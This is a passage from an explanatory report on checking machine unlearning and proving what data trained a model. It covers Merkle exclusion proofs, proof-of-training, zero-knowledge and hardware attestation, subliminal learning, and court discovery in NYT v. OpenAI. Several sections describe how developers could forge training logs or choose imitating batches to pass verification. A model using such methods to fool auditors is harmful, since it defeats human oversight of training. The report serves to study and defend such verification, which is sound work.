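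Newer methods have not solved the problem. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 versions of the 8-billion-parameter model a fixed amount of further training after trying to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The results fell into three groups:

| Methods | Effect of unlearning | Accuracy regained on the targeted questions |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Almost none | Less than 1 percentage point |
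| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | Lower accuracy on the topic, with general text largely unaffected | 6–30 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | Severe general damage | 0–1 point |

The only versions that both lost the knowledge and failed to regain it were too badly damaged to be useful.

An unlearned model that is trained again on the deleted material may regain some of its accuracy through new learning, so these experiments need a control. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models again on deleted TOFU material and compared them with a model retrained without it. Models unlearned with three common methods recovered the material quickly. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but not as much as retraining did.

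*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to regain forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. A developer could therefore accidentally restore that content in a routine update, so a check made on the day of unlearning would not cover later versions of the model.

Other experiments suggest that the changes are often shallow. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found little difference in the first two-thirds of the layers. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn the model's internal representation into words. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material consistently moved the weights along the line of the earlier erasure, which suggests that the fine-tuning was undoing the erasure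 rather than changing the weights at random.

A verifier who has the model's weights can test a claim of unlearning by trying to recover the knowledge. Recovering it shows that the model still has the knowledge, but not that the knowledge came from the disputed data. If the attempt fails, the knowledge may still be there, because a different method might recover it.

### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

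Even a verifier who could measure everything about the weights would not be able to confirm that a developer had unlearned the data, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many definitions count a model as having unlearned x if training without x could have produced its weights.
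2. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average.
3. A developer can therefore take each step that used x and look for a batch without x that would have moved the weights in the same way.
4. If such batches exist for every step, the original weights already meet the definition. The developer could claim to have unlearned x without changing the model at all.

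The one-weight model from the discussion of influence functions shows how this can happen. Its loss for a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the average gradient of a batch is θ minus the batch's average. A batch containing 4 and 8 moves θ by the same amount as a batch containing 5 and 7, because both average 6. Nobody could tell from the final weight whether the developer had used the 8.

Thudi and colleagues also tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the real update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by only about 10⁻⁶. Large batches worked best because the averages of large random samples tend to be similar.

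They conclude that whether a model has unlearned data depends on the procedure used, not on the resulting weights. A developer can therefore claim only to have run a particular procedure, and must let someone else audit that claim.

This limits what a verifier can prove, but the claim that a model doesn't depend on x still has meaning, because a developer who searches for batches that imitate x is using x to guide the search. A verifier can also use the weights to disprove a claim of unlearning, for instance if the model still recites a long passage it supposedly forgot.

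### Checking the process

A verifier could instead ask for a record of the retraining and repeat its steps. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two ways for a developer to cheat this check. In the first, the developer retrains without the deleted data but chooses each batch to resemble one that contained it. Every step is genuine, so the verifier finds no errors. In the second, the developer edits the record of the original training run, which is faster but leaves small errors. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

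| Model | Repeating the recorded steps | Chance that a planted-marker check accepts the deletion | Score on the deleted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | Not applicable | Less than 10⁻¹⁹ | 100% |
| Honest retraining | Passes | 99.8% | 84% |
| Retraining with chosen batches | Passes exactly | 99.7% | 82–84% |
| Edited record | Passes if the verifier tolerates small errors | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 100% |

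Retraining with chosen batches passed both checks, so neither can rule out this kind of cheating. But the experiment showed little benefit to the developer. The resulting model did no better on the deleted pictures than an honestly retrained one, and training took slightly longer. Editing the record kept the model's full performance on the deleted pictures, but the planted markers revealed the edit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that the errors left by earlier forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than normal variation between reruns, so a strict verifier could detect them.

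Cryptography can replace the verifier's rerun with a proof. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol with four steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the training records and a list of deleted records.
2. After each round of training, the developer proves that the new model came from running an agreed procedure on the committed data.
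3. When a user requests deletion, the developer runs an agreed unlearning procedure, moves the record to the deleted list, and proves that it did both.
4. The user receives a proof that the record is on the list. Later proofs must show that no record on the list has returned to the training data.

For a linear model trained on 100 records, proving that retraining had removed ten of them took about five minutes, and checking the proof took almost two. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the proof of training alone took 24 minutes. This implementation is far from practical for commercial language models.

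A valid proof shows that the developer ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure removes what the model learned. A developer could prove that it ran gradient ascent correctly while the knowledge remained recoverable. The agreement must also specify how training batches are selected, or the developer could still choose batches that imitate the deleted data. The protocol identifies each record by a unique label, and Eisenhofer and colleagues do not cover the case in which the same data returns under another label. The planner could receive a valid proof that the chats were gone while all forty practice problems stayed in the training data.

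### Deletion after a disputed output

If a model gave an answer in June and the developer deleted the disputed data in July, the deletion doesn't show whether the June answer depended on the data. Even perfect unlearning changes only what the model does afterwards. It has no effect on a proof already published, a business plan already written, or a second model already trained on the first one's outputs.

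A developer might still offer the unlearned model as a cheaper substitute for retraining, and argue that if it can still produce the disputed answer, the data was unnecessary. With exact unlearning, this would be a fair test, provided that U included all copies and derived data. With approximate unlearning, the result could mislead in either direction. Suppose the developer tries to unlearn the forty practice problems, and the model still gives the planner's rule in 280 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 300 before. This could mean that the model didn't need the problems or that the unlearning failed.

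If the rate fell to 5 in 1,000, the model may have depended on the problems, or the method may have damaged its knowledge of scheduling in general. In tests by Ataee and Triantafillou, RMU cut accuracy by 48% on the targeted questions and by 28% on related questions that it should not have affected.

Deletion can also destroy the evidence needed to settle the dispute. Measuring how much the June answer depended on the data requires the June weights, or the training data and code needed to recreate them. A claimant who wants the data deleted and the dispute settled should ask the developer to give an auditor or a court a sealed copy of these before deleting anything. This may be hard to reconcile with a privacy request, because the sealed copy would contain the data that the person wants erased.

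## Records and proofs of the training run

A developer cannot prove from a finished model's weights alone that it left certain data out, so it also needs a record of the training run. The verifier must then check that nobody has altered the record and that training on the recorded data produces the model. Standard cryptography makes the first check easy. The second is much harder, and most researchers in this area are looking for ways to do it with less computation.

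### Hashes, commitments and exclusion proofs

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a training set in March, as a commitment, and show the data to a judge in October. If the judge's copy gives the published hash, it is the data the developer had in March. If the content is short enough to guess, the developer must add a secret random number before hashing, so that outsiders can't check their guesses against the published hash.

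A Merkle tree lets the developer prove that an item is in the dataset without revealing the whole dataset, which a single hash of all the data would require. The developer hashes each item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an item is in the dataset, the developer reveals the item and one further hash per level of the tree, which is enough to recalculate the root. A dataset of a billion items requires 30 of these hashes.

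To be able to prove that an item is absent, the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree. Suppose a dataset has eight texts with these (much shortened) hashes: 07, 19, 23, 41, 58, 76, 83 and 95. The claimant's text has the hash 64. The exclusion proof has three steps:

1. The developer reveals 58 and 76, the combined hash of the last two entries, and the combined hash of the first four.
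2. The verifier hashes 58 and 76 together, combines the result with the hash of the last two entries, and combines that with the hash of the first four.
3. If this gives the published root, 58 and 76 are the fifth and sixth entries. In a sorted list, 64 would have to come between them, and there is no place between them.

Even if Olmo 3's developers made a separate entry for each of its 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, such a proof would take less than three kilobytes. The proof works only if the list is sorted. A developer who had put 64 at the front could give the same proof, so somebody has to check the order of the whole list once. It also shows only that the text is missing from the developer's list, and the developer may have trained on other data.

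### Repeating parts of the run

A verifier can connect the list to the model by repeating some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to show who had trained a model, for instance after a theft. The developer saves checkpoints and records which batches of data were used between them. The verifier loads some of these checkpoints, trains each on the batches that followed it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware causes small differences between runs, so the verifier accepts a result that is close enough.

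Jia and colleagues wanted a false log to cost at least as much as real training. That would deter a thief, but a developer who wants to hide a source has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, under which no false account of the data should pass if a developer could feasibly compute it. Their verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and makes four checks:

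- *Starting point and order*: hash the dataset, use the hash to start a random number generator, and confirm that the generator gives the recorded starting weights and data order. Changing one character of one text would change the entire order.
- *Recent memory*: a model fits a text best just after training on it. The verifier tests about 1% of the data from each stretch of training and confirms that the fit peaks at the next checkpoint.
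- *Size of the changes*: look for checkpoints between which the weights moved unusually far.
- *Reruns*: repeat the training for any stretch that looks suspicious.

The first two checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, and reruns add to that. In tests on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the checks exposed a log that joined two different runs, a log with invented checkpoints, and a log that listed data the developer had skipped.

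Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier does not know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues secretly enlarged one stretch of training by 50% with similar web text, or by 5% with computer code. The memory check did not detect either addition, but the weights moved suspiciously far and a rerun confirmed the change. A modest addition in a few places would escape detection, and they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that does not exist yet. The planner's forty practice problems might well enter at that stage.

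### Forged logs and exact recomputation

A check that accepts close but inexact results leaves room for cheating. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that a developer accused of training on a record can produce a log that omits the record and still passes. The method worked for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It failed for records that were very unlike the rest. A log that passes such a check is therefore weak evidence that the developer left out an ordinary record.

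A verifier can respond by requiring an exact match. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* reports an argument by Baluta and colleagues that a rerun with the original random seeds, software and hardware should match to the last digit, and that the known forgeries never do. Its own experiments confirmed that honest reruns on the same type of chip match exactly if the training software always performs its calculations in the same order. On a different type of chip, differences of up to about one millionth remained, so a verifier without the original hardware could reject an honest log.

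The exact standard matters most when only one record is missing. Forgeries that replaced whole batches usually produced errors large enough for even a tolerant verifier to detect. But when a forged log omitted a single record and training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in large models, the error was sometimes no larger than in an honest rerun.

Making training exactly repeatable seems practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that it adds 1.6–8.2% to training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. A verifier may also be able to rule out forgery mathematically. Baluta et al. (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give conditions under which no other data could have produced a given training step. These conditions held at every checkpoint sampled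 in their experiments. Baluta presented this test as a way for courts to resolve copyright disputes over training data.

A developer can still pass exact recomputation by actually retraining the model on batches chosen to imitate the missing data. The first check by Choi and colleagues prevents this because the hash of the dataset determines the order of the training data, so the developer cannot choose the batches.

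### Training Witnesses

Reruns normally require stored checkpoints, each as large as the model. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replaced most of this storage with short fingerprints and moved the reruns into the training run itself. A recording program works alongside the training software and produces a certificate that others can check later. For every update of the weights, it does the following:

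1. It records fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser's state (running totals that the training software keeps), together with hashes of the data batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from the record so far. About 1% of the time, this number triggers a replay, in which the program restores the earlier state, repeats the declared training step and compares the results.
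4. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new record, and moves on to a new signing key.

The records form a chain, so changing an old one would break the link to the next. The weights after one update must also match the weights before the next, which prevents extra training between records. The number in step 3 depends on the recorded result, so the developer has to commit to the result before learning whether the program will check it.

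The fingerprint of the weights must be quick to compute because the program needs it at every update. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q with random perpendicular columns, and hash the much smaller product θQ. A change Δ to the weights leaves this product the same only if ΔQ = 0. If Q were a single column of equal numbers, θQ would be proportional to the sum of each row. Changing one weight would alter the sum, but changes to two weights could cancel out. With 50 random columns, a change that leaves θQ the same has to alter at least 51 weights in every row it touches. A change that large is easier to catch by comparing individual weights during a replay.

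Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch by adjusting a model with 100 million parameters to answer differently on chosen texts without changing its sketch. The sketch still revealed the change in every altered model they report.

If a developer falsifies k updates, the probability that the program replays none of them is 0.99ᵏ. This is 37% for 100 false updates and 5% for 300. In the experiments, detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was almost certain for the amounts of data that earlier research had found were enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. But the forty practice problems could fit in one batch, and a single false update would go undetected 99% of the time. For a short post-training stage, a developer could replay every update, which would roughly double the computation for that stage.

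The tests covered models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With 1% of updates replayed, training on two processors took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These timings come from runs of 100 million tokens, far shorter than commercial pretraining.

The certificate also contains a hash for every run of a fixed number of tokens in the data. Someone with a disputed passage can hash it in the same way and look for a match. Liu and Sharma distinguish a membership query, which is meant to expose undeclared data such as a test set, from an exclusion query, which is meant to expose a false claim to have withheld a sample. Which of these the certificate can support depends on what the developer makes available:

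| What the developer opens | Exposes undeclared data | Exposes a false claim to have withheld a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights only | Yes | No |
| Answers only | No | No |

The last column describes the claim a developer makes when it denies using someone's work. Checking that claim requires open data, but a developer that trains on customers' conversations could hardly publish them. An auditor with confidential access might be able to check the claim instead. Even then, the hashes match only exact runs of tokens, so they would not detect a paraphrase.

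The guarantee also requires the verifier to know the initial weights and optimiser state. The declared training step must be a short program, because the developer could hide data in the code of a long one. The verifier must also register each run in advance and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, the developer could keep restarting until the replays missed every false update.

The most doubtful assumption is that the developer cannot alter or imitate the recording program. In the mathematical proof, cryptography guarantees how the program behaves, but the faster version that Liu and Sharma built relies on scrambled code running on the developer's own machine. They describe this version's security as an engineering assumption. That security may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have launched, but a company facing a large damages claim would have a strong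 reason to break the program and would fully control the machine it runs on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, in which a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset while keeping the model and the data secret. The developer could then prove in the same way that the list of hashes is sorted and that the hash of the claimant's text is not in it. Nobody would have to reveal the data or trust a program on the developer's machine.

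Such proofs are usually quick to check but slow to produce. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first proof system for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma say it takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report about 250 seconds for one fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps in sequence would take about 29 days. They also cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that proving a full training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

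The older systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the developer ran, because they require exact arithmetic, while training chips round their results at every step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the actual calculation:

1. Before training, the developer publishes Merkle roots for the dataset and the initial weights, and a hash of the model's design.
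2. During training, the software publishes hashes of intermediate results, while devices that the auditor controls record the traffic between computers.
3. The auditor picks a training step and some of the numbers calculated in it.
4. The developer repeats that step and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers follow from the committed data and weights.

If at least 1% of the numbers in a calculation are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error. Training on an undeclared text would slightly change most of the numbers in the gradient, so this check should catch it in any step the auditor picks, but it could go undetected in the other steps.

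For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2–10%, mostly to make the calculations exactly repeatable. They estimate that producing and checking the proofs would add a further fraction of a percent. This is far below the 500,000-fold estimate, partly because the design requires proofs for only a sample of the run.

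Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients, at a useful scale. Difficulties there could force them to redesign the protocol. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models. In a dispute about private chats, proving the pretraining run would help little if the chats were added in post-training.

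Proofs for narrower claims are closer to practical use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer adds a sample from outside the permitted data or skips an update. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a developer clipped the gradients and added the noise required for differential privacy, steps that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. It also describes a proof that needs much less computation but shows only that a committed model reaches a claimed loss on inputs the auditor chose, so a model could pass regardless of what else its developer had trained it on.

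*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs generally reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the procedure private. For the near term, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning randomly chosen parts of committed records on computers with no network connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature.

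### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip also provides attestation, a signed statement containing the hash of the software it loaded, which an outsider can check with the manufacturer's key. Attestation of the program alone would not show which data it read. But if the training program hashes its data as it reads them and records the hash of the final weights, attestation can connect the data to the weights without zero-knowledge proofs.

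Until recently, these environments were mostly limited to ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how newer hardware extends the protection to the graphics chips that do most of the computation and to the connections between them.

Developers with older equipment can protect only the checking. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the random noise, the model and the checking program in a secure processor, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics chips, and recomputes a random part of the results. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer saves cryptographic evidence during fine-tuning, and a customer can later have a secure processor recompute selected parts. The customer learns whether the check passed but does not see the model.

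*PAL\*M* (2026) attests to the preparation of datasets as well as the training. It uses a kind of hash that the software can update as it adds items, so it does not have to rehash a huge dataset after every change.

With secure hardware, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. *PAL\*M* cites attacks such as TEE.fail, which breaks the protection by tapping the connection to a server's memory. The attacker needs access to the server, which the developer has in a dispute over training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

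### What the record has to cover

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether the model was also trained in other runs. For example, a developer could publish a certificate for pretraining and then fine-tune the model on private conversations without recording the fine-tuning. If a run starts from an existing model, its record must link to the record of how that model was trained, and so on back to random weights. A complete chain records the cause of every change to the weights, so if the developer trained the model further without recording it, the released weights would differ from the last recorded weights.

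A developer might also train a second model elsewhere and use its outputs. Only a check on the developer's computers could find a run that is missing from every record. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test for whether a data centre is secretly training a large model. The test relies on the fact that computers can answer users' questions while working in separate groups but cannot train a large model that way. It would probably miss a small fine-tuning run, which needs far less equipment.

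The record must also belong to the model that gave the disputed answer. Companies update their chatbots often, and a user who sees only the output cannot tell which weights produced it. If the operator logs a hash of the weights with every answer, an auditor can compare it with the last hash in the training record. A dishonest operator could log a false hash, so attestation by the chip that ran the model, or a zero-knowledge proof of the answer, would be stronger evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one zero-knowledge system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes newer systems that prove a whole generated text at once, so the developer does not have to prove the growing text again for each new token.

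A record that the developer assembled after a complaint needs much closer scrutiny than a commitment it published beforehand, when it could not have known which text to leave off the list.

### Why a record of the text is not a record of the ideas

Hashes identify exact strings of characters, so a proof that the planner's chats were excluded from training would not show whether the forty practice problems made from them were also excluded.

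The developer could reduce this problem by committing to its data processing as well as the final training set. The record for each practice problem would then list the program that wrote it and the hash of the chat the program read. An auditor could start from the planner's chats and follow these links to the forty problems without recognising the rule in its new wording. This works only if every program keeps such links, and many datasets contain text copied from websites that recorded no source.

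Text written by another model is a harder problem, because it may pass on information that no reader could find in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, but the student sometimes took on the preference and even gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

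Later experiments found the effect in more ordinary training material. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text. Filters removed paraphrases that hinted at the animal or changed the meaning, but student models still picked up the preference, strongly for two of the five animals and weakly for two others. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks and reported a method that can identify and block it.

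The effect has clear limits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between different model families. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, Qwen students named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that several studies have found the effect brittle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The experiments described here transferred simple preferences, and they do not show that a student could learn a delivery rule or a mathematical proof from unrelated numbers. In the planner's case, the practice problems are a much simpler explanation of the result.

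Still, the experiments show that reading a training set, or hashing every line of it, cannot always reveal what a model learned from it. If a teacher model trained on private chats and then wrote exercises for a student model from the same family, the chats could have some influence on the student even if every exercise looked unrelated to them. To rule this out, a developer needs a record of which models wrote the training text and a training record for each of those models.

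## How courts and regulators find out what was used

Few developers keep tamper-proof records of training, but a judge can order a developer to hand over its files, make its engineers testify under oath, and penalise it for destroying evidence. The main copyright cases about AI have therefore depended on documents, admissions and text that a model reproduced. None of the rulings discussed here relied on membership inference or attribution scores. For example, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the 2025 decision in Bartz v. Anthropic relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. The FTC's deletion orders likewise concerned how companies had obtained and kept data, not the results of tests on their models.

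### What a claimant has to prove

In a US copyright case, the claimant must show that it owns the work and that the defendant more likely than not copied protected parts of it. The best evidence is direct, such as a download log. Without it, the claimant can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works have similarities better explained by copying than by coincidence. The shared material must also include enough of the author's own expression, not just facts, ideas or methods.

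A defendant accused of copying can argue that it created its work independently, but an honest denial may not be enough. In 1976, a US court found that George Harrison had taken the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier hit, "He's So Fine". The court accepted that he had not done so deliberately, but he had known the earlier song and the melodies were almost identical. A developer whose model reproduces a long passage is in a similar position. If the passage was in the training data, the model had access to it, and the developer's belief that the model produced the words independently is a weak defence. The developer would have a much better defence if it could show that neither the work nor anything derived from it was in the training data.

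The no-dependence claim has limited importance in these cases because putting a book into a training set involves copying it, and an author can sue over that copy even if the book had no effect on the model. Developers usually answer that the copying was fair use. This US defence permits some unauthorised copying, but the defendant has to prove that it applies.

The planner could not rely on copyright and would have to claim breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret. US trade secret law allows a competitor to discover the same secret independently, so a court would have to decide whether the model's answer came from the planner's chats.

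### Getting as far as the records

A claimant normally gets access to a developer's files only if the complaint is specific enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, but the details it needs may be in those files. Authors suing the software company Databricks had this problem in August 2025, when Judge Charles Breyer dismissed their claims about its model DBRX as "far too generalized", according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025). Their claims about an older model, MPT, continued. The authors later returned with evidence from Databricks's own files, which they might never have obtained without the surviving claims. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Breyer then let the DBRX claims go ahead.

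Databricks argued that the new complaint alleged only that the company copied the books while developing DBRX, not that it trained the final model on them. Judge Breyer rejected that argument, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these lawsuits. A developer may therefore be liable for copying books even if it never used them to train the finished model.

Model outputs can also get a case started. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed authors to pursue claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Stein relied on two outputs about novels by George R. R. Martin. Statistical evidence such as the O'Reilly study might be useful at this stage, because the allegations in a complaint only have to be plausible.

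### New York Times v. OpenAI: inspecting the training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The Times's complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to get them. More than two years after the lawsuit began, OpenAI was still asking the court for those prompts and for permission to question a consultant who had worked on the examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The prompts would show how much of the articles' text the newspaper had supplied.

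In February 2024, the Times asked for a complete list of the items in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI instead offered to let the newspaper inspect the data. At a hearing that September, its lawyers told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers' lawyers and experts could search the training data there on OpenAI's laptops.

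The two sides disagree about how well this worked. In a later court filing, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a change requested by the Times wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

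The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run for them. They were still arguing about how to search the data a year after their first request, even though they had a court order for access that outside researchers almost never get.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for ordinary users, from its training or by fetching web pages while answering. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million.

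In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT user logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), OpenAI had not explained how the disclosure would endanger users' privacy, given that a protective order restricted access to the logs. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext because OpenAI was removing identifying details. District Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

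OpenAI first produced the sample with about 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result unusable. A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

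Even a sample of 20 million conversations can miss rare cases. If it were random and contained no reproduced articles, the true rate would very probably be below 1 in 6.7 million, which would still allow up to about 1,500 cases in 10 billion conversations. The publishers argue that the sample was not representative. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the selected conversations because it had deleted some and failed to process others, which left too few in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages.

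The logs also can't show whether a particular article was in the training data. An article may appear in an answer because ChatGPT fetched it, and a model may have trained on an article it never reproduces.

### The motion for sanctions

In January 2026, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco testified on the company's behalf. Wang later found that he had been unable to answer properly and ordered further testimony. Wang's order (2026) recounts the publishers' complaint that Monaco could not say whether OpenAI's filter covered their content. After the second session, in April, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding its ability to search its data.

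Their motion, filed on July 9, describes an internal programme called Project Giraffe, which began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. They allege that OpenAI built tools to find their content in its training data and to test whether ChatGPT reproduced it. They also say that the company had 78 million conversations by June 2023, and that it removed identifying details from them either by then or later. Yet in May 2025, Monaco had stated in writing that OpenAI had no system for searching a large set of conversation logs for specific content.

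The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They ask the court to do four things:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations
- treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic reproduction of their articles
- tell the jury about these findings
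- make OpenAI pay their costs for obtaining the evidence

The second request would have the court settle a factual question without a measurement, on the grounds that OpenAI had prevented a fair one. US courts can do this when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. If a party has lost electronic evidence, a judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party, but only after finding that the party intended to keep it from the other side.

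OpenAI rejects the accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". The company says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing an unusually large amount of evidence. It told the court that the motion misrepresents events and objects to routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). At earlier hearings, its lawyers said Project Giraffe was designed to answer a different but closely related question.

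Outsiders can't easily judge that defence, because much of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. A tool that finds passages a model is likely to reproduce may not be able to list every Times article in a training set, but it might have given the publishers a useful partial answer two years earlier.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. OpenAI's page on the lawsuit mentions orders as late as October 2026 but no sanctions decision, although the page is selective and omits the order for 88 million more logs. The parties now mainly dispute whether OpenAI was allowed to use the articles, rather than whether it used them. In September, both sides asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI argued that the law permits training on publicly available works, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026),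 while the Times argued that OpenAI had copied its work to build commercial substitutes.

That decision was still pending on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Rijo also describes a brief in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The court may therefore need to know whether an article used in an answer came from the model's weights or from its context.

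### Four cases and the evidence in them

The evidence took a different form in each of four other cases:

| Case | Evidence that the developer used the data | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Delaware | Comparison of training questions with the claimant's text | Copying proved; fair use rejected |
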